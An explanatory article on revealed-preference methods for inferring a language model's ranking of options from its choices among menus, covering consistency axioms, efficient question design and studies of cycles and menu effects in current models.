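# Inferring an AI System's Preference Ranking from Its Choices Among Sets of Options

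## What does it mean to infer a ranking from choices?

A preference ranking lists options in order, from the one an agent would take first to the one it would take last. Economists infer such rankings from what people pick, using a method called revealed preference that dates from the 1930s. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied the method to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. They offered a model several sets of options, recorded which option it took from each, and looked for a single order that would explain the picks. If the picks are consistent, the order can be deduced from them. Language models' picks are often inconsistent because they shift with an option's position on the list, the wording of the question and the other options listed.

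A ranking is most immediately useful to people who hand decisions to an AI system. Someone who lets a model invest their savings cannot write an instruction for every trade-off, so the model's own pattern of choice determines the rest. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured that pattern for twelve models choosing between investment portfolios. Safety evaluators want to know whether a model will steer its work towards some tasks, put less effort into others, or choose against its users' wishes. AI welfare researchers ask whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, and regard preferences as one possible reason to think they do.

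An observer has to infer a model's ranking from its choices because the ranking does not seem to be readable from the model's training. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models generally leaned more towards the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Developers train models to do tedious work, so the training objective does not obviously explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues could not trace where it comes from because they had no access to models from before this training. The observer is therefore in the position of the econometrician described by Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, who has the behaviour and tries to recover the objective, whereas an engineer takes an objective as given and computes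 the behaviour that serves it.

"Preference" here means only a pattern in choices. Some philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind, which they say machines lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even on this view, a machine's behaviour may look like choice according to an order, which is all the method requires.

### Four tasks, eleven menus

This example uses four of the task types that Wang and colleagues used: writing one-sentence metaphors, writing crossword clues, converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and sorting words alphabetically. The picks are hypothetical.

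Each task is an option, and a menu is the set of options offered in one question. Four tasks make eleven menus with at least two options: six pairs, four triples and the full set. A choice function is a rule that gives the option picked from each menu. The general definition requires only that every non-empty menu yields a pick and that the pick comes from that menu.

A ranking has to meet much stricter requirements. It must be complete, so that any two tasks stand in some order, and transitive, so that a task above a second task is also above everything below that second task. Suppose the model's ranking, from highest to lowest, is metaphors, clues, conversion, sorting. We can then predict its picks from all eleven menus, because it should take the highest-ranked task on each. It should take metaphors from the seven menus that contain metaphors, clues from the three that contain clues but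 no metaphors, and conversion from the one remaining menu.

Most choice functions on four tasks do not match any ranking. With two possible picks from each pair, three from each triple and four from the full set, there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. There are only 24 rankings of the four tasks, and each produces exactly one choice function. A model that picked at random, once from each menu, would match some ranking about once in 864 attempts. Saying that a model has a ranking is therefore a strong claim that its picks could easily refute, and an observer can often test it without going through all eleven menus.

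One complication is that a language model may choose differently when asked the same question repeatedly. In 100 trials, for example, it may choose metaphors 80 times and clues 20 times, so the choice shares on that menu are 0.8 and 0.2. The crudest way to recover a choice function is to treat the option with the largest share as the one chosen. Models of noisy choice use the shares themselves.

### Revealed preference and how it fails

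The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to rid the theory of consumer demand of "utility", which nobody could observe. Bossert and Suzumura recount the history in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009). Samuelson started from purchases at given prices and incomes. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals the first as better than the second. Samuelson's one postulate was that the shopper's purchases must then never reveal the second as better than the first. From this alone he derived nearly every restriction on demand that the older theory had obtained from utility. A decade later he summed up the approach by writing that shoppers reveal their preference pattern through what they buy, "if there is such a consistent pattern". With language models, most of the difficulty is in determining whether such a pattern exists.

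Shop prices limit which menus an economist can observe. Under that limit, Samuelson's postulate does not guarantee that the revealed order is transitive when there are three or more goods. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow removed the limit by letting any finite set of options serve as a menu. The postulate then guarantees an ordering that accounts for every choice, and the proof is elementary. Arrow's setting fits experiments on language models, because the observer can put any list of options in a question.

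Samuelson's postulate is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Under WARP, an agent that picks A from a menu containing B never picks B from a menu containing A. The following two picks violate it.

- From metaphors, clues and sorting, the model picks metaphors.
- From metaphors, clues and conversion, the model picks clues.

The first pick requires metaphors to rank above clues, the second requires the opposite, and no ranking can do both.

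A cycle is a set of choices that runs in a circle:

- The model picks metaphors over clues, and clues over conversion.
- It picks conversion over metaphors.

No two of these picks contradict each other directly, because each pair of tasks comes up only once. The model violates WARP when the observer offers all three tasks together, because whichever task it picks, it has already passed over that task for one of the other two.

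Cycles worry economists because they can cost money. Bossert and Suzumura repeat an example by Howard Raiffa in which Mr. Jones owns property A but prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A realtor who knows this offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a small premium each time. Mr. Jones accepts every offer and ends up with the property he began with and less money. Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model with cyclic choices would expose its user to the same losses.

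In a menu reversal, adding or removing a third option changes which of two options the model favours:

- From metaphors and clues, the model picks metaphors.
- From metaphors, clues and sorting, the model picks clues.

The model never chooses sorting, but whether sorting is on the menu changes which of the other two options it chooses. When the data are choice shares, a reversal is a change in which of those two is chosen more often. If the leading option's margin only shrinks, the fault is milder and the order stays the same.

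A reversal can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were also an orange. Another visitor would stay for tea rather than go home, but goes home when the host also offers cocaine. In both examples, the third option changes what it means to choose either of the other two. Taking an apple and leaving an orange differs from taking the last piece of fruit. A violation of WARP therefore shows that no ranking fits the options *as the observer has described them*, though one might fit a more detailed description.

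### What a language model does when it chooses

A language model makes a choice in response to a prompt, the text it receives, which labels each option. Wang and colleagues labelled two tasks A and B and told the model to write the letter of its chosen task on the first line, then carry out that task. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect models, adopted the same format. Having to do the task matters to these researchers. Economists call any preference inferred from choice "revealed", but researchers who study language models often use the word for choices whose consequences the model then faces, and call preferences about outcomes it only reads about "stated".

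To interpret an answer of "A" as a choice of metaphors, the observer must look up which task was labelled A in that trial. Some models favour one letter or one position regardless of the task assigned to it. Wang and colleagues therefore randomised the positions, and *Social Priors* showed every pair in both orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also randomised the labels and varied the wording of the instructions.

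The answer itself comes out of a random draw. A language model writes in tokens, units of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the observer can usually set. When the answer is a single letter, the odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. Suppose A leads by one point and other tokens have negligible probability. The model then answers A in 73% of trials at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2, and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%. Temperature affects the size of A's lead but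 not which letter leads. A choice share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Buchanan and Foster kept it at 1, as did Wang and colleagues.

This relation holds for answers that the model gives immediately. Many current models first write out their reasoning, sampling each token, and different samples of reasoning may end in different letters. The choice share is still the fraction of trials that end in A, but no single gap in scores explains it, and changing the temperature could in principle change which option is chosen more often. Buchanan and Foster studied only models answering without reasoning, and liken their choices to fast, associative judgement in people.

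Sometimes the model gives neither letter. It may refuse or begin with something else. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that matched none of the options. Some of these tokens are probably only formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter. For models whose answers they had to sample, Buchanan and Foster estimated preferences from the valid answers alone. This is harmless if the failures are spread evenly across the options, but if the model often refuses one task in particular, it discards the informative trials. *Social Priors* instead offered opting out as a choice and fixed its score at zero, so a task with a score below zero is one the model tends to avoid when it can.

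Testing a language model differs from questioning a person in ways that mostly help the observer. People remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent. A language model retains nothing between trials if each one runs in a fresh context (a new session with no earlier text), so agreement between trials cannot come from memory. Buchanan and Foster isolated every query for this reason. Repetition is also cheap and causes no fatigue. Wang and colleagues collected about 2,500 forced choices from each of their 20 models, along with sessions of free activity, for roughly $800 in total.

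An observer can calculate an open-weight model's choice shares without sampling, because anyone can download and inspect the model's internals. One run gives the exact score of each letter, and these scores determine the shares that repeated sampling would approach. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven such models directly. They mostly had to estimate the shares for the five proprietary models in their study from repeated answers, as one would with human subjects.

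Economists have no comparable score for people and have to reconstruct strength of preference from choices. But a score belongs to a letter in one particular prompt, and it mixes the model's preference for the option with its bias toward the letter and the letter's place on the list. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolio under both letters, Google's Gemma 4 31B still placed nearly all of its probability on one of them. Reading scores directly removes sampling error but not the influence of position or wording.

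### Choosing from a menu and choosing between menus

In all of these experiments the observer supplies the menu and the model picks from it. Economists also study choices *between* menus, in which an agent first decides which set of options to have and later picks one. David Kreps showed in 1979 that uncertainty about one's future tastes can make a larger menu attractive. An agent unsure whether it will want metaphors or clues tomorrow, for example, does well to keep both available. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described an agent that prefers a smaller menu because the missing option would tempt it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, add an agent that expects others to judge its decision in hindsight. Their example is a physician who would rather not have an experimental treatment on the list, since it may later turn out to have been the best one. In their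 model this worry changes which menus the physician wants but not which treatment she picks from a given menu. A system's preference for long or short menus can therefore vary while its picks from each menu stay the same, and the observer infers the ranking of the options from those picks.

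## Which menus does it take to fix a ranking?

Suppose the model is perfectly consistent, meaning it has a fixed ranking and always chooses the highest-ranked option on a menu. Real language models are less consistent, but this assumption lets us work out how many menus an observer needs even in the best case, and which menus no others can replace.

### Pairs fix the ranking and triples test it

The observer offers the model every pair and every triple of the four tasks, and the picks obey WARP. The observer ranks one task above another if the model picked it from that pair. This orders every pair, and the order is transitive because a cycle among three tasks would make any pick from their triple violate WARP. No other ranking fits, because it would reverse at least one pair and contradict the model's pick from that pair.

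The same argument works for any number of options, and it also predicts choices from larger menus. If the model picks metaphors over each of the other three tasks in pairs, it cannot pick clues from all four without violating WARP.

The choices from the six pairs already give the whole ranking, so the four triples serve only to check whether the model has a ranking at all. A model that picked at random from each pair would still produce a transitive order with probability 24/64, or 3/8. If it also picked at random from each triple, the probability that all ten choices fit one ranking would be only 1/216.

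In 1971 Amartya Sen split this kind of consistency into two conditions, one for removing options from a menu and one for adding them. The contraction condition, α, requires that the pick from a menu also be the pick from every smaller menu that still contains it. If the model picks metaphors from all four tasks, it must also pick metaphors when offered only metaphors and sorting. Even a simple rule, such as always taking the second-longest task, can violate α. A model following that rule writes 200 words when offered essays of 100, 200 and 300 words, but writes 100 when offered only 100 and 200. No ranking of the three lengths fits both picks.

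A model that names one option from each menu obeys WARP if it satisfies α on every menu. Suppose it violated WARP by picking A from one menu and B from another, when both menus contain A and B. By α, it would then have to pick both A and B from the pair, which is impossible because it names only one option.

The expansion condition, β, matters only when the model may name several options as equally good. If it names two options together from one menu, then from any larger menu containing them it must name both or neither. Suppose it names both options when offered conversion and sorting, and both when offered clues and conversion, but only clues when offered clues and sorting. Offered all three, it names clues and conversion but not sorting. This violates β because adding clues broke the tie between conversion and sorting. In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, Gray states the general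 theorem that picks from every menu reveal an underlying preference exactly when they satisfy both α and β.

A weaker expansion condition, γ, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the combined menu. The example with clues, conversion and sorting satisfies γ. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, cite Sen's result that choices satisfy both α and γ exactly when some preference relation explains them. Ties in such a relation need not be transitive, as the example shows.

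### A list fixed in advance needs every pair

An observer who writes all the questions before seeing any answers cannot leave out a single pair, however many larger menus the list contains. Take two rankings that differ only in their last two places:

- metaphors, clues, conversion, sorting
- metaphors, clues, sorting, conversion

Both rankings lead to the same pick from any menu that includes metaphors or clues, because those two tasks rank above conversion and sorting in both. Only the menu that pairs conversion with sorting can tell the rankings apart, so the list must include it. The observer cannot know beforehand which two tasks the model ranks last, so the list must include every pair.

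Ten options make 45 pairs, and those 45 pairs are the shortest fixed list of menus that can identify every possible ranking. If one pair is missing, some rankings can't be identified, even with all 968 menus of three or more options.

This argument assumes that the model names only its favourite. *Which Experiments Test a Model?* (Healy and Leo, 2025) also considers questions that ask for the best two options on a menu. With three options, the observer can ask for the best one and then for the best two, and these two questions can replace the three pairwise ones.

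### What adapting the questions saves

An observer who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers can skip many pairs. If the model picks metaphors over clues and clues over conversion, transitivity already places metaphors above conversion.

The number of possible answers limits how few questions can fix a ranking. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and a question about a pair has two possible answers. Twenty-one questions allow at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 sequences of answers, too few for every ranking to have its own. The observer therefore needs at least 22 questions in the worst case, which is log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 rounded up.

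A simple method comes close to this. The observer keeps a ranked list and compares each new option with the one in the middle, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, until only one place remains. Ranking ten options this way takes at most 25 questions. Merge insertion, a more elaborate sorting method from 1959, takes at most 22.

Larger menus reduce the number further. The observer offers all ten options, removes the winner, offers the remaining nine, and continues until the model has picked from the last two. That takes nine menus, and no method that relies on single picks can use fewer. To learn that the fifth-place option beats the sixth, the observer needs a menu from which the model picks the fifth while the sixth is available, because no other menu would give a different pick if those two swapped places. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking needs such a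 menu, and a single pick can settle only one pair.

| Method for ten options | Questions | Option descriptions shown | Can the answers reveal an inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, fixed in advance | 45 | 90 | Yes |
| Adaptive pairs, merge insertion | at most 22 | at most 44 | No |
| Successive menus, winner removed | 9 | 54 | No |

The last column shows what the observer loses by asking fewer questions. An efficient adaptive method never asks a question whose answer the observer could already deduce, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. The nine successive menus allow 10 × 9 × … × 2 sequences of answers, exactly one for each ranking, so a model that chose at random would seem to have a perfectly consistent ranking. On the 45 fixed pairs, random picks would fit a ranking only about once in 9.7 million attempts. With adaptive questioning, one wrong answer also affects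 which questions come next and can misplace several options.

### Asking for part of a ranking

An observer may only want to know which task the model likes best, or which tasks it would rather do than nothing. Answering these questions can take far fewer menus than finding the full ranking. But the picks may reveal more than the observer asked for, a problem that doesn't arise when the observer wants the full ranking.

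*Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) studies when an observer can learn one fact about a ranking and nothing else. A survey designer might want this because it protects people's privacy or because extra information is costly to collect. Here, a list of menus is exact for a question if the picks always reveal the answer and any two rankings with the same answer produce the same picks.

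The question "Which of these three tasks is your favourite?" has an exact list, which is the single menu containing all three. "Is metaphors your favourite?" has no exact list, because any menu that could settle it would sometimes also reveal more than the question asks, such as whether clues or sorting comes first when metaphors does not. Azrieli and colleagues proved that, unless the agent accepts stated odds for its reward, an observer can guarantee it a strict reason to answer a partial question truthfully only if the question has an exact list.

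In *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, Kumar (2026) worked out which partial questions have exact lists and which menus each one needs. The method starts from the permutohedron, a shape with a corner for every ranking and an edge between any two rankings that differ only by swapping two neighbouring options. With three options, the six rankings form a hexagon, and with four, the 24 rankings form a solid with square and hexagonal faces.

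A menu separates two rankings joined by an edge if its top-ranked option differs between them. This happens when the menu contains both swapped options and nothing ranked above them. With four tasks, four menus can reveal a swap of the top two, two can reveal a swap of the middle two, and only the menu of just those two can reveal a swap of the bottom two.

### The three-option case by hand

Write M for metaphors, C for clues and S for sorting, so that MCS is the ranking with metaphors first and sorting last. Going once around the hexagon gives these six edges:

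| Swap | Rankings at the two ends | Menus that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| M and C at the top | MCS and CMS | {M, C} and {M, C, S} |
| M and S at the bottom | CMS and CSM | {M, S} |
| C and S at the top | CSM and SCM | {C, S} and {M, C, S} |
| M and C at the bottom | SCM and SMC | {M, C} |
| M and S at the top | SMC and MSC | {M, S} and {M, C, S} |
| C and S at the bottom | MSC and MCS | {C, S} |

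Offering a menu removes every edge that lists it. Rankings that are still connected lead to the same choice from every menu offered, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

With three tasks, the choice from the full menu identifies the favourite but not the order of the other two, so two rankings remain possible. The choices from the three two-task menus identify the full ranking. Adding the full menu to them would provide no new information about the ranking.

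Now suppose the observer wants to know everything except how clues and sorting compare when metaphors comes first. The observer must cut five edges but keep the one between MSC and MCS, which rules out the menu {C, S} because it would cut that edge. The menus {M, C} and {M, S} cut four of the five, leaving the edge between CSM and SCM, where metaphors comes last. With {C, S} ruled out, only the full menu can cut that edge. The observer therefore needs exactly three menus: {M, C}, {M, S} and {M, C, S}.

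The question "Is sorting last?" has no exact list, because any list of menus that answers it also reveals something more. The list must include {C, S} to separate MCS from MSC, and {M, S} to separate CMS from CSM. These two menus are enough to answer the question, since sorting is last exactly when the model never picks it from either one. But if sorting is not last, the picks also show whether it is first or second.

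Kumar's general theorem gives the conditions under which some list of menus cuts exactly a given set of edges. On a square face, the two swaps involve four different options, so a menu that detects one swap detects it whatever the order of the other two options. On a hexagonal face, three neighbouring options change places, and a menu that detects a swap of two of them below the third also detects that swap above it. A further condition applies when the observer wants to detect a swap above the third option but not below it. The list may then need a larger menu, and the observer must be willing to learn everything that menu reveals.

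If a question has an exact list, it has a unique smallest one, which every other exact list contains. The smallest list therefore also takes the least effort to offer, even if some menus take more effort than others. Azrieli and colleagues proved that this list exists, and Kumar later showed how to construct it from the edges that need cutting.

### Shortlists

Kumar applied the theorem to shortlists, with a set of products and an outside option such as receiving nothing. A product is acceptable if it ranks above the outside option. The same setup fits a language model that can choose among tasks or opt out, as in *Social Priors*.

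The observer wants the model's best acceptable tasks as an unordered list. Kumar considered every rule for the length of that list that meets four conditions. The list contains only acceptable tasks, it never skips a better task in favour of a worse one, it is empty only if no task is acceptable, and it treats all the tasks alike. Only two such rules have exact lists of menus:

- The observer can ask for the favourite acceptable task, using one menu that contains every task and the opt-out.
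- The observer can ask for all the acceptable tasks, using one pair for each task, with the task set against the opt-out.

With ten tasks, the first rule takes one question and the second takes ten. Fully ranking the ten tasks and the opt-out would take 55 pairwise comparisons if the pairs were fixed in advance. Asking for all acceptable tasks doesn't show how the model ranks them.

No exact list exists for the best *k* acceptable tasks when *k* is more than one but less than the number of tasks. Suppose metaphors, clues and sorting all beat opting out, and the observer wants to find the best two. If the tasks rank in that order, the shortlist is metaphors and clues, but swapping clues and sorting changes it to metaphors and sorting. To detect this change, the observer needs a menu that contains clues and sorting but not metaphors. If metaphors ranks third, the same menu reveals whether clues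 or sorting comes first, even though the shortlist is clues and sorting either way.

The observer can still find the best two options from single picks, but must also learn something about their order. The result also depends on the model naming one option at a time. Azrieli and colleagues show that an observer can elicit the top *k* options of a fixed menu directly if the agent names *k* options, receives one of them drawn at random with equal odds, and trusts those odds.

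### When learning more is acceptable

Healy and Leo drop the requirement that the picks reveal nothing extra. Their observer sorts the possible rankings into groups and needs only enough menus to tell which group the agent's ranking belongs to. This is closer to studying a language model, where the researcher usually has no privacy to protect and mainly wants to ask fewer questions.

Their main theorem uses the same edges. If the groups cover all possible rankings, a list of menus is sufficient exactly when it cuts every edge between two rankings in different groups, whether or not it cuts other edges. "Is sorting last?" now has a solution, which is to offer the two pairs that compare sorting with each of the other tasks. Finding the smallest list becomes a covering problem of choosing the fewest menus that together cut all the required edges. Unlike Kumar's smallest exact list, this list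 may not be unique, and finding it quickly becomes hard as the number of options grows.

Healy and Leo use the approach to test expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Take three gambles and a fourth that is a mixture of them. Under the theory, the mixture cannot rank first or last. The observer can test this with three pairs, each offering the mixture and one of the other gambles, while a full ranking of the four gambles would take six pairs. If the agent picks the mixture in all three pairs or in none, its choices violate the theory.

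Real preferences can also fall into groups that are possible to tell apart with a few questions. Healy and Leo took an older dataset in which 42 people ranked seven breakfast items, and sorted the rankings into two clusters by similarity. Choices from three pairs were enough to place every person in the right cluster, compared with 21 pairs for a full ranking. The choice between coffee cake and buttered toast alone placed all but one person correctly.

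Assumptions about the ranking can also reduce the number of questions needed, at some risk. If an agent prefers more money to less, the observer can find where a cheeseburger ranks among ten sums of money by pairing it with each sum, which takes ten questions. An observer who chooses each pair based on earlier answers needs at most four. Without the assumption about money, ranking all eleven options with pairs fixed in advance would take 55.

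In a more extreme example, Healy and Leo generated nine random rankings of nine options and divided the rankings into three groups of three. If the observer assumes that the agent has one of these nine rankings, a single menu of three options identifies its group, because each group has a different favourite among the three. But nine options have 362,880 possible rankings, and an agent with any of the others would also pick one of the three, so the observer would assign it to a group without detecting the error. Identifying the group and also detecting rankings outside the nine takes at least 24 menus, not far below the 36 pairs that reveal the full ranking.

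All of these lists assume that the agent chooses consistently. Healy and Leo suggest checking this by including more menus than necessary. When several menus cut the same edge, the observer can classify the agent twice, from different sets of answers. If the two classifications disagree, the agent's picks do not all come from one fixed ranking.

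## How consistently do language models choose from menus?

The question lists in the previous section work only if the model always picks its highest-ranked option. Real models don't always do this. Their picks from pairs sometimes form cycles, and their picks sometimes change when an option is added to or removed from the menu. Published failure rates range from about 2% to 65%, and much of that spread exists because researchers count different things as failures.

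Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of picks. Two of the eight are cycles, so random picks would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Seven options form 21 pairs, which allow 2,097,152 patterns, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking. One cyclic triple rules out a ranking of all seven options, so a model with very few cyclic triples can still often fail to fit a ranking when researchers count whole sets instead of triples.

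### Cycles among pairs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. In one pair, a student copies a classmate's answer sheet and a boy throws rocks at grazing cows. The resulting ranking is of how wrong the acts are, not of what the model would rather do, but the test for consistency is the same.

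The researchers used six versions of the list, from severe violations to mild ones, and showed each pair in both orders, so each model faced 12 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly and checked whether the more likely answers in each set fit one ranking.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking (of 12) | Sets that fit with every share at 90% or more (of 12) | Cyclic triples (of 420) |
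|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 14 |

In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices fit one ranking, although only 39 of the 2,100 triples (about 2%) were cyclic. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained a single cyclic triple. In those sets, the three options in the cycle rank next to each other, and the other four have fixed places above or below them.

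The 60% figure also depends on a lenient threshold, since a share of 51% counts as a pick. When Wasson and colleagues required a share of at least 90% on every pair, only 8 sets passed. DeepSeek's choices usually fit a ranking, but never with shares of at least 90% on all 21 pairs.

They also tried a looser account, in which the model has several rankings and draws one at random for each choice. Only 13 sets fit it. A set can fit a single majority order without fitting this account. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. The majority picks fit the order A, B, C. But every ranking the model draws would have to place A above B and B above C, so the model should pick A over C every time.

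Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's 12 sets hid this instability, because four of the five models then appeared to have a ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues write that the same is true of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show GPT-5.2's averaged ranking in both sets at one level of severity.

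Three of the same researchers had earlier found far fewer violations in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta has since replaced. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used gambles from experiments on people, some of them from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. One set ranges from a 7/24 chance of $5.00, through an 8/24 chance of $4.75, to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles will take the larger prize each time, but may prefer the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, which creates a cycle.

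The Llama models made 60,000 choices. Song and colleagues compared a statistical model of consistent choice with one that allows cycles, and counted a violation when the data were at least about three times as probable under the model that allows cycles. They found 11 violations in 600 comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of them. The base models, which Meta had not yet trained to hold a conversation or follow instructions, had none. Wording also mattered, as six of the 11 violations came from the one format that gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

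Two features of this design make violations hard to find. It counts only violations with clear evidence, so it excludes cycles that rest on choice shares close to one half, which Wasson and colleagues would have counted. It also pools the two orders of each pair, so a model that always chose the first gamble would have a choice share of exactly one half on every pair and violate neither of the tested conditions. Such position-based answers could partly explain why the base models showed no clear violations.

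#### Capability and reasoning

More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues had their 20 models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two questions, mostly taken from Quora, and then answer the chosen one. Cycles became less frequent as scores on a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Mazeika and colleagues had reported the same trend for stated preferences in 2025.

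Part of the trend comes from weaker models answering by position. Each pair appeared once, with positions assigned at random, so a model that strongly favours the first option gives answers that look random and often form cycles. Without the six models most biased by position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. When the models chose between occupational tasks instead of questions, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair way to judge a model's behaviour, but an observer trying to infer a ranking needs to know the cause.

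Asking about each pair only once can also produce cycles by chance, because a model that slightly prefers one option will sometimes pick the other. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found more inconsistency than random variation around one ranking would produce.

Reasoning before answering appears to help. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, some of them with reasoning switched on and off. They used four axioms which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed to be enough for an agent's choices among gambles to maximise expected utility:

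- For completeness, the model had to give a definite answer and keep to it when the two options changed places.
- For transitivity, its picks from three pairs could not form a cycle.
- For continuity, it chose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rose from zero to 100%, it could switch between them only once.
- For independence, its choice between two gambles had to stay the same after the researchers mixed the same third gamble into both.

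Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first, but not all of these results concern the models' own preferences. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its money, so passing required following an instruction and doing some arithmetic. The completeness test mostly measures sensitivity to the order of the options. Only the transitivity test checks for cycles, and Tak and colleagues sometimes left the model's goal unspecified in that test.

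A model's reasoning doesn't always determine its choice, either. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3 8B reasoned at length that an AI has no preferences, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning in all five models because they needed the probabilities of an immediate answer. Their 60% figure may therefore understate how consistently the same models choose when they reason first.

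### What an added option does

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a benchmark published with a software package for analysing choices, reports a menu reversal in a hiring decision by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded by newer ones. The candidate has five years' experience building data pipelines in Python and led a migration that cut processing delays by 40%, but has no computer science degree and has never worked on distributed systems. The prompt gives the model explicit if/then rules for choosing an action.

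- From "hold" and "phone screen", the model picks "phone screen".
- From "reject", "hold" and "phone screen", the model picks "hold".

Together the two picks violate both WARP and the contraction condition, α, because the model picks "hold" from the larger menu but switches to an interview when "reject" is removed. Listing "reject" therefore changes whether the candidate gets an interview, even though the model does not pick "reject".

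PrefGraph attributes the reversal to the compromise effect, which researchers first studied in consumers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), one of the works that test language models for the effect, explains that it occurs when a new option makes one of the original two look like a compromise, and more people choose that option. "Hold" is the milder of two actions on the short menu and the middle of three on the long menu. PrefGraph also found that adding "fast-track", at the other end of the scale, moved picks towards the middle.

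Two other explanations fit the hiring case. First, "hold" may change meaning between menus. When "reject" isn't available, putting a candidate on hold is the only way to turn them down, but next to "reject" it means keeping them in reserve. As with the dinner guest and the last apple, describing the options in more detail might remove the contradiction. Second, the position of "hold" in the list may affect the choice. It is in the middle of the list PrefGraph prints, as well as the middle of the scale, and PrefGraph doesn't describe shuffling the options.

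The full benchmark covers five kinds of office decision, with ten cases each and five styles of prompt, for 250 configurations. In each one, GPT-4o-mini chose from all ten pairs of five actions and from five of the ten possible triples. With the temperature at zero, the share of configurations in which all 15 picks fit one ranking varied with the kind of decision:

| Decision | Configurations that fit one ranking | Menu reversals |
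|---|---|---|
| Responding to system alerts | 92% | 2 |
| Routing support tickets | 88% | 3 |
| Approving purchases | 84% | 8 |
| Moderating content | 82% | 9 |
| Screening job applicants | 74% | 15 |

Random picks would fit a ranking about once in 2,000 attempts, so GPT-4o-mini's choices were far from random even on its worst task. No prompt style was best on every task. The if/then rules produced a perfect score on purchases but the lowest score of all, 60%, on job applicants. The model was sometimes more consistent on hard cases than on clear ones. In content moderation, its choices fit a ranking in 60% of clear cases and in every ambiguous or adversarial case.

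PrefGraph then repeated each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Answers varied on only 8 to 12% of the menus, so the model mostly repeats its pick from a given menu, even when that pick contradicts its pick from another. More sampling would not remove such contradictions. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because PrefGraph notes that only 150 of the 250 configurations had enough data for its analysis.

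#### Changes in odds

An added option can also change the ratio of two other options' choice shares without reversing their order. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that this ratio should be the same in every menu that contains both options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a model picks metaphors twice as often as clues when offered only those two, it should still do so when sorting is added to the menu. Some studies of language models use "IIA" for a weaker requirement, that the *order* of the two options should not change.

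In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Luce's condition with 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and controlled unusually carefully for noise and position. The task was to label short texts, such as messages from bank customers, so there was a right answer and the results concern preferences only by analogy.

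The researchers took each text's correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated highest, then added a third label. Every kind of third label changed the odds between the first two, even a news topic unrelated to banking that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, compared with slightly under 1.2 between repeats of the same question.

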